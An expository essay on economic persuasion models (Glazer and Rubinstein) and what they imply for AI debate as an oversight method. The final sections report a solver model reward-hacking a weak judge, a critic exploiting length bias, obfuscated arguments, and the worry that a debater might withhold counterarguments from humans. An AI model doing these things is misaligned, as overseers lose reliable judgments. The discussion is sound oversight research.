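Counting all mistakes equally can hide large differences in how often the speaker is accepted. Suppose both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and the speaker deserves acceptance if their sum is 6, 8 or 10. Demanding a score of 5 and checking at random each lead to eight mistakes in 25 states. But the speaker is accepted 36% of the time under the first rule and 68% under the second.

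Glazer and Rubinstein give conditions under which the judge does not need to flip a coin. Scores must be spread evenly over a square, as in the job example, and a higher score must never count against the speaker. The undeserving states must also form a closed region that is convex, meaning that averaging two undeserving records never produces a deserving one. The best rule then sets a threshold for each aspect.

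When the averaging condition fails, random checking can make fewer mistakes than any fixed rule. Suppose again that scores run from 1 to 5, but the speaker now deserves acceptance unless either score is 1 or both are 2. The speaker should be rejected with scores of 1 and 5 or 5 and 1, but accepted with their average, 3 and 3. Random checking makes 4.5 mistakes in this example, while a fixed rule makes at least 5.

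Not all of these results extend to more aspects. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, shows that the L-principle still gives a lower bound on mistakes, but is generally enough to find the best rule only when the judge can check all but one of the aspects. In one of his examples, the judge should accept if an even number of three yes-or-no aspects are "yes". The L-principle's lower bound is two mistakes. But a speaker can make an odd number look even by lying about a single aspect, and one random check misses that lie two-thirds of the time. The best rule therefore makes 2⅔ mistakes, compared with three for the best fixed rule. Sher gives a larger linear programme that works in general.

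The yes-or-no decision also makes the judge's task harder. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, keep the applicant with two scores between 0 and 1, but assume he wants the employer to believe their total is as high as possible. A single random check can then reveal both scores. The applicant states what share of his total comes from the first score, and the employer tests the first skill with that probability and otherwise tests the second.

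If the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, an honest applicant says that 75% of his total comes from the first skill, and the employer can work out the total of 0.8 from either test. If he says 50% instead, the employer will infer a total of 1.2 from testing the first skill or 0.4 from testing the second. These are equally likely and average 0.8, so he gains nothing. But if he needed a total of 1 to get hired, he would say 50%, because that would give him an even chance of being hired.

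### Credibility without commitment

So far the judge has committed to his rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that he does not have to in the finite two-aspect model, because there is always a credible optimal rule.

Suppose there are three possible testimonies in the lawyer example, and the lawyer tells the truth when the two witnesses' testimonies differ. When they are the same, he changes one of them, choosing at random between two lies. For example, if both witnesses gave testimony 1, he reports "1 and 2" half the time and "1 and 3" half the time. If both gave testimony 3, he reports "1 and 3" or "2 and 3".

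A judge who hears "1 and 3" should then assign a 50% chance to the report being true, 25% to both witnesses having given testimony 1, and 25% to both having given testimony 3. Investigating either witness would expose one of the two possible lies, and the lies are equally likely, so he is willing to choose between the witnesses by tossing a coin. If the witness confirms the report, the lawyer is twice as likely to be honest as lying, so the judge wants to release the suspect, as the optimal rule requires.

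The balance is delicate because the judge has no positive reason to use a fair coin. But if he usually investigated the first witness, lawyers would start lying about the second, and he would then want to investigate that one.

By the credibility result, a judge who cannot commit to a rule in advance can still do as well as one who can. This largely answers the objection that such rules are useless because real judges cannot bind themselves. Sher extends the result to any finite number of states and any limit on what the judge can check. Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, find that commitment is also unnecessary in a class of problems with several informed people.

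But worse outcomes can also be stable, as in the 2001 debate. In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) study a buyer who can check one attribute of a product and cannot commit. In one family of equilibria, the seller says which few attributes are best, and the buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. At some prices, the buyer does no better than if he had ignored the seller and checked any attribute at random. Commitment would still be valuable for settling which outcome everyone expects.

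### If the speaker chooses the evidence

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) remove the judge's control over what he sees. The speaker picks one piece of the hard evidence available to him, and the judge can only decide whether it is persuasive. This model covers the 2001 problem with five aspects and one speaker, and the 2004 model if the judge is not allowed to check at random.

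Randomness no longer helps the judge. When he accepts some evidence only part of the time, the speaker would rely on it in certain states. If the deserving states among these are together more probable than the undeserving ones, the judge does at least as well by accepting the evidence more often. If they are less probable, he does at least as well by never accepting it. Repeating this step removes all the randomness. In the 2004 model, by contrast, a random check makes the speaker reveal more than the judge verifies.

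Losing control of the check would therefore hurt the judge in the lawyer's case, since he would make I − 1 mistakes instead of I/2. It doesn't hurt him when a fixed rule is already optimal, as with the two job scores. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, found no significant difference in a laboratory version of the job-score problem.

The 2006 paper also proves that in finite problems every optimal rule is credible. In one example, a television producer wants a guest with firm political views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 20% each, a pretender who can sound like either with probability 30%, and ignorant and able only to stay silent with probability 30%. If the producer infers only that a candidate who sounds like a dove is able to do so, the chance that he is a real dove is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%. The same holds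 for hawks, so she rejects everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. She would be wrong only 30% of the time if she invited anyone who took a position. This rule is credible if pretenders choose between the two positions at random, because only half of them then sound like doves, and the chance that an apparent dove is real rises to 4/7.

The best rule may not be credible if the judge has more than two options. Suppose he can make a high award, a low award or none, and the speaker always prefers more. Speakers who deserve a high award can show only document A, while those who deserve a low award can show either A or B. A wrong award is as bad as a right one is good, and 60% of speakers deserve the low award. The best rule is to make a low award for B and none for A. Under this rule, only speakers who deserve a high award show A, so a judge who sees A would want to make the high award. If speakers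 expected this, they would all show A. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, shows that neither commitment nor randomness has any value if the judge's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's, a condition that every yes-or-no decision satisfies.

Finding the best rule is also harder in this model. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) proves that it is computationally hard even to get within a factor of slightly less than two of the optimum.

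### Speakers who are bad at lying

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein 2012) removes hard evidence from the model. It begins with a man who tried to get into a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him that she was admitting only people who were meeting a friend inside. He learned from this which lie to tell, and said that he was meeting a friend.

In the model, the judge asks several yes-or-no questions and announces a list of conditions of the form "if you answered this, you must also have answered that". He commits to accepting anyone whose answers satisfy them all. A fully rational speaker would always find such answers, so the judge would learn nothing.

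Glazer and Rubinstein instead assume that the speaker starts from the truth. If his true answers break a condition, he changes the answer that the condition rules out and checks whether the new answers satisfy every condition on the list. If they don't, he returns to the truth and tries another condition that it breaks. If none of these changes works, he tells the truth.

Suppose the judge wants to accept only people whose truthful answers to all three questions are the same. If he says "your second and third answers must match your first", anyone can see what to change. He can instead arrange the questions in a circle and say "if an answer differs from the next one, the next two answers must match each other". The same answers satisfy both rules, but the second rule is much less helpful to liars.

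If someone's true answers are yes, no, no, his third answer differs from his first, so one condition requires his second to match his first. He changes it and gets yes, yes, no, which breaks another condition. Someone whose true answers are yes, yes, no changes them to no, yes, no, and so on through all six inconsistent patterns and back to the start. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

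They work out exactly when such a list exists. Sometimes the list must also guide deserving speakers to a lie, because the judge has to reject their true answers to trap someone else. Sometimes no list works. For example, the judge cannot single out people who would truthfully answer yes to exactly one of three questions.

To test the assumption about how people lie, they asked 545 people who had studied game theory about their bedtime, their favourite cake and whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date. The participants then saw six conditions and answered the questions again, knowing that their answers had to satisfy the conditions for them to enter a $100 lottery and that nobody could check whether the answers were true.

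| Participants' original answers | Gave acceptable answers | Median time if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the conditions | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Broke them, but the conditions pointed to an acceptable lie | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Broke them, and the conditions pointed to another unacceptable answer | 36% | 317 seconds |

Of the successful liars in the middle group, 68% gave the answers that the conditions pointed to, which supports the idea that people start from the truth and follow the rule. But more than a third of the people the rule should have kept out still got in, typically after about five minutes. There were only eight possible sets of answers, so anyone who tried them all would have succeeded.

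## Which results carry over to AI debate

Researchers on AI debate have made little use of Glazer and Rubinstein's work. Two papers use closely related models without citing it: *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* by Kovařík and Carey (2019), and *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* by Alexander Heckett and Vincent Conitzer. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the British government's AI Security Institute asks under what assumptions debate fails, and whether limiting the form of a deceptive system's messages could make them more informative. The institute refers researchers to Milgrom, Kamenica and Gentzkow, and several other economists, but not to Glazer and Rubinstein, whose models bear directly on both questions.

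There seems to be no published account of how Glazer and Rubinstein's results apply to AI debate, but one can compare the assumptions. Their judge follows a designed rule and applies it without error, and their debaters play as well as possible. In the version of the 2001 debate that produces no mistakes, a small check is also enough to expose a false claim.

### Designed rules and literal readings

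Kovařík and Carey study a game they call feature debate. The state of the world is a long list of features, which correspond to Glazer and Rubinstein's aspects. Two debaters who know the whole list each answer a question about the world with a number between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing features, up to a limit. They cannot misreport a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because an opponent could point to a lie, and the judge could then test it and penalise the liar. The judge works out the expected answer from the features he has seen, without inferring anything from the debaters' choice of which to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to that expected answer does better.

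This judge is reliable if each debater has time to reveal every feature that matters, but he can be completely wrong if each has time for all but one. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples is a question whose answer is yes only if several conditions hold. Suppose a bridge must meet ten safety requirements, with an independent and even chance of meeting each one, and each debater can reveal three facts. If the bridge meets all ten, one debater shows that it meets three of them, and the other reveals facts that have nothing to do with safety. The judge then puts the chance that the bridge meets the other seven at 1 in 128 and sides with the wrong debater.

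A judge who considered why the debaters chose their evidence would reach the right verdict on the bridge. The debater who says it is unsafe needs to show only one failed requirement, so if he talks about something else, no requirement has failed. In the 2001 problem with five aspects, a literal reader almost always sees one aspect for each side and has to guess, so he makes mistakes in 15 of the 32 states, compared with three under the best sequential rule.

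Literal reading also gives an advantage to whoever speaks last. Suppose the question is whether the number of lit lamps in a row of a hundred is odd. The judge expects nearly all of them to be off, but they are all on. Each time a debater reveals a lit lamp, the judge assumes that there are no more and changes his answer. The last speaker can change it again by revealing another lit lamp, or keep it the same by revealing something irrelevant.

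Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest treating a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign. If swapping the speakers changes the winner in a yes-or-no decision, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Under the best rule in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper, swapping the speakers changes the winner in six of the 32 states.

The order stops mattering if each fact is an independent piece of evidence. But a literal judge then compares only the strongest few arguments on each side, so a debater who has many more arguments of the same strength gets no credit for the extra ones. Heckett and Conitzer show how a designed rule can give credit for them.

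In their example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or harmed productivity. He knows that there were 40 increases in 200 historical periods, and that 32 of them support one side and eight the other, but he doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists who know all the cases each submit four that support their own side, and he checks all eight. Both economists can always find four, so he can't learn which side has the 32 if he reads the cases literally.

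However, the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets of four, while the other has only 70. The politician can exploit this by marking some sets in advance. For each economist, he marks each of the roughly 65 million possible sets of four periods with a probability of about 0.45%. A marked set beats an unmarked one. If both economists submit marked sets, he looks up the winner in a table he filled in beforehand by tossing a coin for each pair.

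The stronger economist has about 162 marked sets on average. The weaker one has none 73% of the time, and when he has one or two, the stronger economist can almost certainly find a set that beats them all. The politician therefore sides with the wrong economist with a probability of at most 0.000035. The marks work, even though they are unrelated to the minimum wage, because the economist with more evidence is more likely to have whatever an arbitrary rule requires. Grouping the aspects in the 2001 model helps for the same reason.

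The obvious drawback is complexity. The full rule is a table of about 65 million rows by 65 million columns, or roughly four quadrillion entries, and the economists have to know it to play well. Even with five aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein found that rules simple enough to put into words can make more mistakes. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem. Calculating a given rule's error is easier, but still takes longer as the table grows.

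The rule also relies on each economist knowing the other's cases. If they don't, the politician can rank all the sets at random and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Each economist then only has to find his own best set. The weaker economist has the highest-ranked set with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), so the politician is wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Extra evidence helps less than it does with shared knowledge, though. With shared knowledge, the achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial as the stronger side's advantage in options grows, but in some problems without it, no rule can bring the error below half the ratio of the weaker side's options to the stronger side's.

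Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge can commit to any table he likes. They leave open how well he can do without committing to one, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rules in their own models are credible.

### When one flaw is enough

The politician could do better with a much simpler rule, modelled on the mistake-free version of the 2001 debate. He could ask one economist to list nine supporting cases, let the other challenge one of them, and check only that case. An economist with 32 cases can name nine real ones, but an economist with eight has to include a false one. The politician never makes a mistake and checks one case instead of eight.

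AI debate relies on the same idea, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge needs to read. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the fewest bits the judge can inspect, in the transcript or in the data the question is about, and still decide correctly.

Suppose the answer depends on a long computation in which each step combines two bits. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. Naming one of m steps takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total. For a computation with a trillion steps, that is about 43 bits.

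Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of advice for each input length. For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least around 20 bits to settle any question that depends on every bit of the input. They give this figure as the amount needed however hard the problem, but the total in their construction also depends on the length of the computation.

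They also show that checking at random barely helps. A judge who accepts an error rate of up to a third can go at most three bits below the minimum. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, by contrast, random checks are valuable because the judge has no opponent to tell him where to look.

The judge reads very little, but Alice has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to find her mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power. In the 2001 model, Bob's task is trivial because each debater knows every aspect. In a long argument, he may be sure there is a flaw and still be unable to find it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the opponent can do no better than guess. If one step in a thousand is wrong, Bob has a one in a thousand chance of picking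 it, and a judge who checks only the step he picks will nearly always side with Alice even though she is lying.

A single flaw must also be enough to defeat the claim. Irving and colleagues warned that many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. The list of nine cases avoids this problem by replacing a question of balance with the claim that every item on the list is true. But this works because all the cases count equally and the politician knows that nine are enough. If the evidence varied in strength, he would also have to judge how much weight to give each case.

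### Judges who make mistakes

A debater who finds the flaw in an opponent's argument can still lose if the judge doesn't act on it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates on a logical reasoning task in which an AI judge picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

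Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Each question asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one experiment they instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for one statement. Other experiments used AI models as judges.

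| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

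The gain for human judges is encouraging but probably smaller than it looks. Those who read debates finished about nine points ahead of those with a single adviser, but they started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the AI judges had less room to improve.

The single adviser's failure is not evidence against the 2004 rules, because the protocol did not include a check of any fact. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that when a single adviser presents no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether it doesn't exist or the adviser is hiding it.

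Carro and colleagues asked their judges which statement was correct, and did not test a rule for what to infer from a debater's choice of arguments. No published experiment on AI debate appears to have compared a designed rule with a literal reading of the arguments, for either human or AI judges. The evidence on whether debate works therefore comes mostly from judges who use their own judgment.

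Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at once in each round because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 model, taking turns is better than speaking at once. These findings are compatible because the best rule in the 2001 model does not favour the second speaker, who wins in 15 of the 32 states.

But a small bias would cancel the benefit of taking turns. Suppose the judge sometimes forgets the rule and sides with the second speaker, which is wrong in 16 of the 32 states. If he does this in more than about 12% of debates, he makes more than 4.5 mistakes on average and would do better with a simultaneous debate. Carro and colleagues also lost less by having debaters speak simultaneously than the 2001 model suggests, because their debates lasted three rounds and each debater could answer the other in the next round.

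### Debaters who play badly

A judge can learn from a debater's choice of argument only if the debater chose well. If the first speaker picks at random among the aspects that favour him, the best rule from the 2001 paper makes 10 mistakes instead of 3. If both speakers pick at random, the rule makes 15, which is no better than taking the arguments literally.

In practice, debaters often play poorly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, most wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer performed poorly, typically by quoting the wrong passages. Training might fix this, but the results so far are mixed.

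In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play a game designed to handle obfuscated arguments. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check. The estimator never has to locate a flaw. In theory, the game rewards an honest prover and a well-calibrated estimator.

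In practice, neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The models answered questions about long passages of text, and a stronger AI model checked the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training, and often split a claim into parts that were barely relevant to it. Guan and Hou started with a one-billion-parameter model, and versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems.

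Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and say it is not just a matter of scale. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and say that their results do not refute the theory. This more cautious reading seems right, because players who have not learned a game cannot show how good players would behave.

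In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had more success with larger models. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

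This worked only after they limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The critic had become better at winning, but this no longer helped the judge find the truth. Better play is useful only if the judge's rule rewards arguments that lead to the truth. In the 2001 model, debaters can say only so much because the judge can take in only so much, whereas here the limit also protected the judge from manipulation.

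A trained debater may also withhold a winning argument on purpose. UK AISI researchers have sketched the argument a developer would need to make before trusting a system trained by debate. One requirement is evidence that training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, and the researchers say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. They worry in particular that a model might avoid certain good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters always use a winning argument if they have one, so the judge can safely treat silence as a concession. If an AI debater withholds such an argument, the same inference would lead the judge to accept a claim that the debater could have refuted.
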